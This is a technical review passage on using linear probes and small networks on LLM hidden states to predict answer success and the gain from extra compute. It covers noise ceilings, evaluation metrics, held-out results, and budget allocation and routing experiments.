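Suppose the true gains have a variance of 0.04 across prompts (a standard deviation of 0.2), and the success rates under both procedures are near 0.5. One answer, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.25, so the average of five answers has a variance of 0.05. The difference between two such averages has a noise variance of 0.10. Even a probe that predicts every true gain perfectly can explain only 0.04/(0.04 + 0.10), or about 29%, of the variance in the labels.

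| Answers per procedure | Noise variance | Highest possible R² | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Neuroscientists call this limit a noise ceiling. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains that if the best model falls short of the ceiling, a better one may exist, but if it reaches a low ceiling, the measurements need improving. For a probe, dividing the measured R² by the ceiling gives the share of variance in the true gains that the probe explains. In this example, a probe with an R² of 0.15 on five-answer labels explains about half of that variance.

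We can estimate the ceiling from the answers. If a fraction p of a prompt's K answers are right, p(1 − p)/(K − 1) estimates the noise variance of that fraction. To estimate the variance of the true gains, we add the noise variances for the two procedures, average the sum over prompts, and subtract that average from the variance of the labels. This requires at least two answers per prompt under each procedure, with the two sets drawn independently.

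Lugoloobi and colleagues measured success rates with ten times as many answers per prompt for the smaller Qwen models as for gpt-oss. A lower correlation for gpt-oss may therefore come partly from noise in its measured success rates. The highest correlation a probe can reach also falls when a model solves almost every problem, because its true success rates then hardly vary.

Noise in the training labels doesn't bias a squared-error fit, but it increases the amount of data the probe needs. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single run is too unstable to use as a label, and averages repeated runs instead. This makes sense when the set of prompts is fixed. If new prompts are easy to find, 1,000 prompts with one answer each will usually train a better probe than 100 prompts with ten answers each. New prompts reduce the effect of sampling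 noise, as repeated answers do, and also provide data on how the gain varies with the hidden state.

### Choosing the layer without inflating the result

A search over 28 layers, 5 token positions and 8 penalties compares 1,120 probes. If we score them all on the test prompts and report the best, its score tends to be too high because we selected it partly for luck. If eight layers were equally good and their test AUROCs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest would on average be 0.04 above its true value. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and so similar errors, but searching over positions and penalties adds to it.

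Researchers with plenty of data can set some aside for choosing the layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used 10,000 trivia questions to pick a layer for each model and did not use those questions again.

Nested cross-validation is needed when the dataset is small, and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses it for its 444 tasks. The outer loop holds out a random 20% of the tasks as a test set. The inner loop divides the other 80% into five parts. It fits every combination of layer and penalty on four parts and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used once for scoring. The combination with the best average score is then fitted again on the full 80% and scored once on the held-out 20%. The study repeats the whole procedure for 50 random splits.

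The layer is chosen again in every split, so the final average measures the whole procedure, including any poor choices of layer. The inner loop picked layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits and layer 29 in 13, with the rest spread over the other six candidates. This variation matters little because the candidates' average inner scores ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. The 50 test sets all come from the same 444 tasks and overlap heavily, so we can't use agreement between them to estimate how much the result would change with new tasks.

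A separate validation set doesn't help much if it is small. For gpt-oss with its longest reasoning, Lugoloobi and colleagues' best probe on MATH had an AUROC of 0.850 in validation and 0.860 on the test. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, they had 149 validation problems and 30 test problems, and the model solved nearly all of them. The AUROC fell from 0.761 in validation to 0.286 on the test, which is worse than chance. Part of the fall is probably because the selected probe had scored well in validation by luck, and the rest because the test result depended on a couple of failed problems.

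### Measuring the predictions

R² compares a probe's squared error with that of always predicting the average label ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a negative R² means the probe does worse than the constant guess. For one reward model and Llama 3.1 8B, Hasanaliyev and colleagues report an R² of 0.45 over all prompts but −0.21 among the mathematics prompts. So most of the overall R² must come from elsewhere, including differences between categories of prompt.

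Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and labels follow an upward straight line, regardless of its slope or offset. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on their order. For pass or fail labels, AUROC measures how well the predictions rank passes above fails. Dado and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which a few extreme gains can dominate, but they found the same pattern between methods with Spearman.

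A probe is calibrated if its predictions are right on average at each predicted value. For example, prompts with a predicted gain of about 0.2 should have an average measured gain of about 0.2. Lugoloobi et al. and Huang et al. improve calibration with Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by a slope, adds an offset, and converts the result to a probability. They fit the slope and offset on held-out data. If the slope is positive, scaling doesn't change the order of the prompts.

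Suppose three prompts have true gains of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and a probe predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both correlations are a perfect 1, while R² is about −566. If we can help only one prompt, we can use the probe to choose the right one. But if help is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds 0.05, the probe's predictions would wrongly lead us to help all three.

Spearman correlation is the natural measure for ranking prompts by predicted gain. Calibration is essential for setting budgets by comparing gains with prices, for choosing between models by comparing the outputs of separate probes, and for putting a predicted success rate into the best-of-k formula. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a probe that predicts the average gain for every prompt is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which prompts to help. R² is sensitive to errors in both ranking and calibration, but label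 noise lowers it.

The most direct way to check the probe's ranking is to average the measured gains of the 20% of test prompts with the highest predicted gains. If the probe had no access to those measurements, their noise averages out, so the estimate needs no correction for a noise ceiling.

Cross-entropy is also hard to interpret without reference points, because with fractional labels even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero. On code, Damani and colleagues report a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.58 for a constant guess and 0.20 for perfect predictions, so their predictor achieves about two thirds of the possible reduction.

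### Small networks and adapters

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of thousands of entries in the hidden state, so it can add up many weak clues, such as the topic or the style of the question. *How Much is Left?* therefore goes too far when it argues that a linear probe is too simple to compute its target from weak features. But the probe can't combine clues in more complicated ways, for instance by treating length as a sign of difficulty only in geometry problems.

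A small neural network can fit nonlinear relationships that a linear probe cannot. Lugoloobi and colleagues test one with a hidden layer of 256 units. For a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, it has about 655,000 weights, compared with 2,560 for a linear probe. If the network succeeds where a linear probe fails, the hidden state contains enough information to predict the outcome, but the network may have computed much of the prediction itself. The extra flexibility also makes it easier to fit noise, and on their data the network was sometimes better than the linear probe and sometimes much worse.

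Training an adapter changes the claim more, because it alters the hidden states themselves. Dado and colleagues state that their adapted states learn to encode information about the gain from retrieval, whereas an ordinary probe only exposes signals already there. Good results with an adapter therefore show only that we can train this model to predict the gain.

The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to save money, but the extra pass over the prompt should, as should whether a separate small text model trained on the same labels would do as well.

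### Training on every token of the answer

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, train their predictor with a method borrowed from reinforcement learning. Like the methods above, it uses the answers to label the prompt, but it also uses the hidden state at every token of the answer.

They define a value V(sₜ) for the state sₜ after t tokens, which is the expected quality of the finished answer given what the model has written so far. Take the seating plan from the dinner example. Suppose that the model starts with one of two approaches, equally often, and that one always works and the other never does. A few tokens into the answer, the value is 1 or 0. At the end of the prompt it is 0.5, the average of the values that may follow. In general,

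V(sₜ) = γ E[V(sₜ₊₁)]

until the answer ends, when the value is the answer's score. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1.

A two-layer network F reads the last layer's hidden state and learns to satisfy this equation. Its error at each step is

δₜ = γF(sₜ₊₁) − F(sₜ)

and at the final token the score replaces F(sₜ₊₁). Training minimises the sum of δₜ² over all tokens of the sampled answers. This is temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction serves as the label for the one before it. Implementations usually hold the later prediction fixed while adjusting the earlier one. If both can move, the network can also reduce the error by making neighbouring values too similar. Once trained, the network needs only the state at the end of the prompt, F(s₀), to predict quality before the model writes anything.

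With γ = 1, the target at that position is the expected score, which is also what a probe trained on averaged answers estimates. With γ below 1, the score is discounted more for longer answers. At γ = 0.99, a prompt the model always answers correctly has a value of about 0.37 if the answer takes 100 tokens and 0.007 if it takes 500, so the network would be predicting length as much as quality. Zhu and colleagues do not state the value of γ they used.

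*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), which trains a similar value probe, argues that fitting the final score directly lets a probe rely on fixed properties of the question, while temporal-difference learning makes it follow the answer step by step. That is a good reason to use temporal-difference learning for predictions partway through an answer, but at the end of the prompt the probe has only the question to use. The method may still help there because each answer supplies hundreds of training states instead of one. However, information about the score has to pass back through hundreds of predictions to reach the prompt, and errors can build up on the way.

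To test the predictor, Zhu and colleagues label a question easy if the model answers it correctly in three attempts out of three, and they choose the cut-off for F(s₀) on validation data. This label is noisy, since a question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time receives it only 51% of the time. Using up to six attempts hardly changed their scores, but this is weak evidence that three are enough, because requiring six correct answers out of six makes the definition of "easy" stricter as well as less noisy. They compared their method with asking the model how hard the question is, measuring agreement between its answers, and using other or fine-tuned language models as judges. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training method. That would require a comparison with the same two-layer network fitted directly to average scores.

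## Held-out tests: how well the prompt's hidden state predicts success

Researchers have tested probes on trivia, mathematics, programming and numerical forecasting, using unseen prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Nearly all of these tests measure how well a probe predicts the quality of the output, not how much it will improve.

### Trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models on about 60,000 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Each prompt contained three example questions with answers, followed by the question to be answered, and the model gave one answer at temperature zero. The researchers used 10,000 of the questions to choose layers, then tested the difference-of-means direction on the rest with five-fold cross-validation.

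| Model | Layers | Best layer | AUROC on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 22 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 64 | 44 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Ministral 8B | 36 | 18 | 0.73 |

The AUROCs had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 across the five parts, so they depended very little on how the questions were split. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 still makes many mistakes. With a cut-off chosen on the training questions, the probes classified 67% to 75% of test questions correctly. These figures seem to give right and wrong answers equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.

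Early layers predicted success poorly. AUROC rose until about the middle of the network and then levelled off, so the exact choice of layer matters less than it appears to in the table. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the AUROCs for layers 14 and 16 differed by only 0.001.

The probe matched its full performance with 2,560 training questions, but it already worked well with 160. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents correctness along a single direction. A simpler explanation is that the probe is built from two averages, which need few examples to estimate, and a ridge or logistic probe might have kept improving with more. Still, 160 questions with one answer each require far fewer labels than the 300,000 answers in the earlier example.

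Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer. These replies had the lowest probe scores, and the researchers counted them as wrong. Part of the AUROC therefore comes from recognising questions that the model will decline to answer. When the researchers applied the trivia direction to questions about birth years, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. So the direction probably tracks, at least partly, how well known the subject is. That could help in deciding when to retrieve documents, since the model may need to look up obscure people, but this experiment didn't test retrieval.

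### Mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted logistic probes to pass-or-fail labels for several mathematics and programming datasets. On MATH, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 or 0.85 for three small Qwen models and for gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting, but 0.74 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the AUROC was about 0.76 for the first four models and 0.64 for the last.

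Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness on GSM8K when they tested their nonlinear two-layer network on two models that accept both text and images. The AUROC was above 0.9 on MMBench and ScienceQA, two sets of questions with images, but only 0.67 and 0.68 on GSM8K. In the trivia study, probes trained and tested on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of problems correctly, compared with 83% to 96% for simple arithmetic.

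The variety of the prompts probably explains some of this. In the dinner example, a probe that can only tell sums from seating plans would do very well on a mixture of the two but no better than chance on seating plans alone. MATH covers seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, while GSM8K problems are much more alike. Many failures on GSM8K may also come from mistakes partway through the working, which are hard to predict from the question. AUROC therefore depends on the set of prompts as well as the probe, and it is likely to be lower when users all ask similar questions.

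Some of the averages that Lugoloobi and colleagues report need careful interpretation because they give equal weight to MATH, GSM8K and the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored on its majority answer from five attempts, solved one of those 30 problems. The probe's AUROC of 0.931 on AIME therefore means only that it ranked this one problem above 27 of the other 29, but that score raises the model's average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85.

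The same problem affects the conclusion that a single temperature-zero answer is generally easier to predict than a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC is 0.84 for single answers and 0.76 for majority votes. But on MATH the two are nearly equal (0.837 and 0.838), and most of the difference comes from AIME, where the model solved two problems with single answers and five by majority vote.

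For programming, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five programs would pass the tests. The AUROC was 0.90 and 0.91 for two Qwen coding models, which solved about 15% of the tasks, and 0.67 to 0.71 for gpt-oss, which solved nearly 80%. On 444 tasks from the same benchmark, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether the first program would pass. With a perfect verifier, best-of-5 succeeds whenever at least one of the five programs passes. Subtracting the success rate of a single program from that of best-of-5 would give the gain from four more attempts, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not train a probe on that difference.

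Some evidence suggests that prediction improves with model size. Zhu and colleagues compared four models from one family. As size increased from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on ScienceQA and from 0.79 to 0.86 on common-sense questions. The trivia results are less clear, since the 70-billion-parameter model ranked first but the 32-billion-parameter model ranked second to last.

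### Why human difficulty is easier to predict than the model's own

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which come with difficulty scores based on secondary school students' results. The scores come from item response theory, which estimates problem difficulty and student ability together. For each model, the researchers fitted one ridge probe to the human difficulty scores and another to the model's own success rate. They trained each probe on 640 problems and tested it on 2,975. The table gives Spearman correlations on the test problems.

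| Model | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

A model's hidden state predicts students' performance better than the model's own because human difficulty depends only on the problem, and much of it shows in the topic and wording. Even a predictor based on word counts reached 0.72 to 0.74. The models may also partly remember how hard old competition problems are, since these are widely available online, often with their position in a paper that runs roughly from easy to hard. The model's own success rate depends on how its attempts turn out, and it hasn't made any by the end of the prompt.

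The success-rate labels are also harder to predict because gpt-oss's labels have more sampling noise and because problems can tie by having the same success rate. If a model always solves a fraction p of the problems and never solves the others, a probe that ranks every solved problem above every failed one still has a Spearman correlation of only √(3p(1−p)) with the success rate, unless its predictions have the same ties. That is 0.87 when p is 0.5 and 0.64 when p is 0.84, which is about the share of AMC problems that gpt-oss solved by majority vote at its highest reasoning setting. Real success rates include intermediate values, so the true limit is higher, but part of the gap between the two columns comes from the labels rather than the hidden states.

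A model and a student can also find different problems hard. A geometry problem that relies on a diagram may be easy for a student who can see it and impossible for a model that receives only the text. Students may lose marks on a long calculation because they run out of time, while a model can write it out. At every reasoning setting, probes trained on gpt-oss's own results predicted whether its majority answer would be right better than the actual human difficulty scores did, so these probes predict something more specific to the model than how hard people find the problem. The model's own results are therefore the better training target for allocating computation, even though the correlation will look worse.

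Two studies from October 2025 mostly used difficulty labels that didn't come from the model under test. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes to 60 models, using 500 questions from each dataset and five-fold cross-validation. The best Spearman correlations with human labels were 0.88 for AMC problems and 0.81 for problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The best was 0.58 for GSM8K, whose labels were based on other language models' success rates. All three correlations are probably slightly too high, because Lugoloobi and Russell chose the layer and token position on the same folds they used for scoring.

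They conclude that models represent how hard a problem is for humans better than how hard it is for language models. But they tested the two kinds of label on different problems, and the GSM8K problems have a narrower range of difficulty. The AMC comparison in the table above is better evidence because it uses both kinds of label on the same problems.

Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.84 on AMC, close to the 0.88 of the best 70-billion-parameter model. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in parameters closed only about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation. A model as small as Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B can solve few of these problems, so its hidden state probably reflects the kind of problem in the prompt rather than progress towards a solution.

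In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to predict the difficulty ratings of mathematics problems from the final layer's hidden state at the last token. They describe the ratings as human annotations. The Spearman correlations between predicted and actual ratings were 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.87 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they controlled for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first output token, the correlations fell to 0.10, 0.43 and 0.29, respectively.

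For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe could hardly rank problems of similar length, topic and uncertainty. Adjusting for all three may be too strict, since uncertainty about the first token is itself a sign of difficulty and had a correlation of 0.60 with the ratings for this model. But the result suggests that a high correlation over a mixed set can come largely from features such as topic, which we could get from the text.

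### Predicting a number before the model writes it

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, predicted what a model would answer rather than whether it would be right. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of 3 to 40 numbers and had it continue the series 100 times. They predicted the mean and median of the 100 answers, as well as the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most likely token. Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so it often doesn't determine a number's size until several tokens into the answer.

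The predictor passes the last token's hidden states from the final eight layers (32,768 numbers in all) through two small neural networks rather than a linear probe. One network predicts the order of magnitude of the answer, and the other predicts its value at that scale.

For series with values between −1 and 1, the network predicted the model's mean answer with a mean squared error of 0.006, a typical error of about 0.08. Using the average of the input series as the prediction gave an error of 0.035, and predicting the same number every time gave 0.260. So the network explained about 98% of the variance in the model's mean answers, but the input average alone explained about 87%. Results were similar for four other models. An ordinary network given the same hidden states had an error of 0.009, so a poor result from one kind of probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

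It isn't clear how much of the forecast was already in the hidden states. They contain information about the input series, and a network with millions of weights could use it to do some of the forecasting itself. Training the same network on the raw numbers would help settle this, but Piskorz and colleagues compared their predictor of the model's answers only with simple averages and the last value in the series.

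Another version of the network predicted the spread of the answers. On unseen synthetic series, intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's answers contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of them. This is closer to predicting gain than any of the tests above. Suppose we score a forecast by its squared error and spend extra computation on averaging k answers. If the model's answers have mean m and variance v, and the true value is y, the expected squared error is

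v/k + (m − y)²

If sampled answers have mean m and variance v, and the true value is y, one answer has an expected squared error of v + (m − y)². Averaging k answers reduces this error by v(1 − 1/k). The reduction depends only on k and v, and the network can predict v. Piskorz and colleagues didn't calculate this reduction. It is also less needed in their setting, because the network can predict the mean answer directly. The network's forecasts of the true next value were about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers, and each forecast took 0.034 seconds, compared with 1.59 seconds to sample one answer.

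This works because averaging numbers requires no verifier and the score has a simple form. For a math problem or a trivia question, the spread of the answers doesn't determine the gain, because a model can give many different wrong answers.

### From predicting success to predicting gain

These tests show that success is fairly predictable across prompts, partly because prompts differ so much in difficulty. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) used 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems and predicted whether each answer was right from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of problems had only one other attempt. The models and data are different, so we can't compare this result directly with the probes above. But it suggests that a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85 is a little less informative than one trial answer, but doesn't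 require generating one.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still fail to predict gain. Suppose a model gets two problems wrong at temperature zero, and its success rates on them with ordinary sampling are 0 and 0.4. With a perfect verifier, going from one sample to eight gains nothing on the first problem and 0.58 on the second. A probe could give both problems the same low score and still have a perfect AUROC, as long as it scored every correctly answered problem higher. The probes for success rates are more relevant because their labels distinguish these two problems. But a Spearman correlation of 0.64 over all problems could come mainly from separating easy problems from hard ones. To judge a probe for allocating samples, we would need to know how well it ranks the problems the model usually fails.

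Good predictions on unseen prompts also don't show that we need the hidden state to make them. In the trivia study, a logistic classifier that used only a separate text embedding of the question had a higher AUROC than the hidden-state direction for five of the six models.

Held-out tests don't show that the model uses the information in its hidden state. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. Lugoloobi and Russell pushed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy", which made its answers shorter and more often correct. In their main example, however, the unaltered model repeated one word until it reached its length limit, so the push may have helped mostly by breaking such loops. They didn't compare it with a push in a random direction.

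Lee and colleagues included random controls when they strengthened the attention heads (units within an attention step) that seemed to respond to easy problems and weakened those that seemed to respond to hard ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the difficulty predicted by an independent probe by 0.135, but altering random heads lowered it by 0.370. Compared with altering other heads with similar activity, strengthening the "hard" heads and weakening the "easy" ones made Llama's answers 289 tokens longer but the DeepSeek-trained model's answers 101 tokens shorter. The heads affect the output, but these results don't show that they work as a common signal of difficulty.

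All these tests require access to hidden states, so outsiders can run them only on models with public weights. The largest model in these studies has 72 billion parameters. Only the developers of closed models can check whether the results hold for those models.

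## Experiments that spend computation where the predicted gain is largest

The direct test of a gain predictor is to fix a computation budget, spend it on the prompts with the largest predicted gain, and compare the result with splitting the budget equally across prompts. Damani and colleagues described this method in full and tried it on mathematics, code and chat. Other researchers have since used similar predictors to choose between models.

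### From predicted gains to sample budgets

For each prompt, the predictor produces a list of marginal gains, up to some maximum number of samples. Adding up the first b entries gives the expected quality with b samples. With n prompts and an average budget of B samples per prompt, the problem is to choose the numbers of samples b₁, …, bₙ that maximise

Σᵢ (Δᵢ₁ + Δᵢ₂ + … + Δᵢ,bᵢ), subject to b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B·n

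where Δᵢⱼ is the predicted gain from the j-th sample on prompt i.

A greedy algorithm solves this. It starts with no samples for any prompt and repeatedly adds one wherever the next predicted gain is largest, until the budget runs out. Suppose three prompts have success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, and we have six samples and a perfect verifier. The best-of-k formula gives these marginal gains:

| Success rate | 1st sample | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
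|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.072 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.041 |

The six largest entries are 0.900, 0.300, 0.210, 0.147, 0.103 and 0.090, so the first prompt gets two samples, the second gets four and the third gets none. The expected number of successes is 1.75, compared with 1.60 if each prompt gets two samples.

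The hardest prompt gets no samples only because the budget is small. With a budget of 30, the same procedure gives the three prompts 2, 8 and 20 samples. Damani and colleagues saw this shift when they divided prompts into three equal groups by predicted success rate. A small budget went mostly to the easy and medium groups, and a large one went mostly to the hard group.

Greedy allocation is optimal here because the gains in each row never increase. The six largest entries in the table therefore never include a prompt's third sample without its first two, and no other six entries have a larger sum. The original preprint justified the algorithm with a more general argument, but the published version assumes that gains decrease. Best-of-k always meets this assumption, but longer reasoning may not, and greedy allocation can then fail. For example, the proof from earlier needs three blocks of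 reasoning, so its marginal gains are 0, 0 and 1. If another prompt gains 0.1 from each block and there are three blocks to allocate, the greedy algorithm gives them all to that prompt and gains 0.3, although giving them to the proof would gain 1.

The allocation is also optimal only for the predicted gains. Greedy allocation tends to select prompts whose gains are overestimated, because overestimation makes a prediction more likely to be among the largest.

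Damani and colleagues call this version "online", although it needs the whole batch of prompts before it can divide the budget. Their "offline" version can handle prompts one at a time. It sorts held-out prompts into bins by the predicted gain from the first sample, then solves the same allocation problem, but gives every prompt in a bin the same number of samples. Each new prompt gets the number stored for its bin. The average number of samples stays within the budget only if new prompts resemble the held-out ones.

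### Results on mathematics, code and chat

| | Mathematics | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answers | Mathstral-7B | StarCoder-15B | Gemma |
| Predictor | Adapter | Two-layer network | Two-layer network |
| Training prompts | 15,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Answers per training prompt | 128 | 100 | 8 |
| Problems never solved | 5% | 50% | – |
| Compared with an equal split | Same success with 25–50% fewer samples at budgets of 8 or more | Better below 8 samples per problem, mixed above | Same reward with 0–10% fewer samples |

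None of these predictors is a linear probe. The type of predictor also changes with the domain, so we can't tell whether results were better in mathematics than in code because of the adapter or because the model could solve nearly all the mathematics problems.

The savings on mathematics are large, but labelling the training set required 1.92 million answers. At a budget of eight samples per problem, a saving of 25% to 50% is two to four samples, so the system would have to answer between about 480,000 and 960,000 problems to save as many answers as the labelling used.

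For chat prompts, even an allocation based on the true gains would save only 15% to 25% of the samples, because the reward model's scores soon stop improving with more answers. Damani and colleagues also tried a test set containing only the 10% of prompts whose answers varied most in reward and the 10% whose answers varied least. The saving rose to 25–40%. This result shows that the predictor can separate extreme cases, but leaving out the middle 80% makes the task much easier, and real chat traffic may be very different.

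They also measured the predictions on their own, for success rates and for the routing experiments described below. A lower loss is better:

| Predicted quantity | Constant guess | Predictor | Perfect predictor | Share of possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on code | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 66% |
| Success rate on mathematics | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 60% |
| Preference for the larger model | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | About a third |
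| Preference for guided search | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | About a third |

The last two rows come closest to predicting a gain, since they compare two procedures on the same prompt. In these rows, the predictor achieves a much smaller share of the possible improvement than it does for success rates.

### Small errors near zero

On code, greedy allocation did worse than an equal split at large budgets. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the half of the problems that the model never solved in 100 attempts. If the predictor gives one of these problems a success rate of 1%, the predicted gain from its 100th sample is 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.0037. That is more than the predicted gain from the 14th sample on a problem with a success rate of 30%, which is 0.0029. Greedy allocation therefore gives the unsolved problem all 100 samples, the most the experiment allowed, before it gives the other problem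 a 14th.

At small budgets the same error does no harm, because a predicted gain of 0.01 is near the bottom of the list. The allocator could also give a problem no samples and return "I don't know". When half the problems are hopeless, skipping them nearly doubles the budget for the rest, which probably explains why greedy allocation performed well at budgets under eight samples per problem.

The predictor was not very good at recognising problems the model would never solve. It placed 74% of code problems on the correct side of the median success rate. Half the problems were never solved, so the median is at or close to zero, and 74% is roughly how often the predictor could tell whether the model would ever solve a problem.

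On code, the binned version beat an equal split at every budget. Binning can also reduce a source of error in the formula. For example, a bin might hold ten problems with a predicted success rate of 1%, nine that the model can never solve and one that it solves 10% of the time. The formula gives a gain of 0.006 for the 50th sample, but the true average gain is 0.00006. The error comes from averaging the success rates before computing the gain, and measuring the gains within the bin would remove it. Damani and colleagues don't say clearly whether they used measured or predicted gains in the bins. Even with predicted gains, binning averages out some of the errors on individual problems.

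### The perfect checker

In the mathematics experiment, the verifier checks each answer against the reference answer, which is not available for a new problem. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a reward model might replace the verifier in practice. In the code experiment, unit tests identify the correct program, which is realistic if the user has already written good tests.

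Without a perfect checker, the formula overstates the value of extra samples, and the error is largest on the hard problems that get most of a large budget. Suppose a model gets a problem right one time in ten and gives the same wrong answer six times in ten. If we take the most common answer, drawing more samples makes the final answer less likely to be right.

A perfect checker also allows a simpler method: drawing samples one at a time and stopping at the first right answer. In the example with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, allowing up to three samples per prompt uses 6.15 samples on average and gets 1.80 prompts right, slightly more than greedy allocation gets right with six samples. This method requires no predictions, but it is slower because the samples can't run in parallel. Damani and colleagues compared their method only with an equal split and with an allocation based on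 the true gains, so their results don't show that predicting in advance is better than stopping early.

Huang and colleagues avoid the assumption of a perfect checker by training on the accuracy of the final answer that each strategy selects. Their strategies are majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and beam search, which extends several partial solutions step by step and keeps the ones that score best. If the reward model often picks a wrong answer to some kind of problem, the labels include that failure. A two-layer network predicts each strategy's accuracy from a description of the strategy and the hidden states of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The system then chooses the strategy with the highest value of

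predicted accuracy − λ_T × tokens − λ_L × seconds

where λ_T and λ_L are the prices of tokens and time. Token counts and times are each strategy's averages on the training problems.

On competition mathematics, this method beat every fixed strategy that used the same amount of computation. When saving time and tokens was given little weight, it mostly chose beam search and reached nearly 50% accuracy at about 40 seconds per problem. As that weight increased, it chose strategies that used less computation. However, the network takes the maximum of each hidden-state entry over all the prompt's tokens, so this result isn't specific to the final token's hidden state.

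### Choosing between a weak and a strong procedure

Damani and colleagues also used their predictor for routing. One experiment routed prompts between Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The other routed them between ordinary sampling from a Llama model and a guided search that scores ten candidate tokens at every step, which takes about ten times as much computation. In the Gemma experiment, the predictor uses only the smaller model to predict which answer is preferable, so the larger one doesn't have to process prompts it won't answer.

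Using the stronger procedure only for the highest-ranked prompts matched the average reward of using it for every prompt, with 50% to 75% of the calls. In some cases the average reward was higher, because the weaker procedure sometimes gives the better answer and the predictor partly identifies those prompts. The predictions were only a little better than a constant guess, but a weak predictor can still save many calls when the stronger procedure makes little difference on most prompts. The test of guided search used only 400 prompts, so its exact savings are less certain.

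### The 70% saving on MATH

Lugoloobi and colleagues used plain linear probes to choose among five options: a Qwen mathematics model, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning. Each option answers five times and returns the most common answer. A separate probe for each option i predicts its probability of success p̂ᵢ(x), and the router picks the option with the highest

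p̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ

where ĉᵢ is the option's average cost on the training problems, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The probes predict quality, but the router chooses by comparing them, so it relies on predicted gains. The results on the 5,000 MATH test problems, counting only the cost of output tokens, were:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
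| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |

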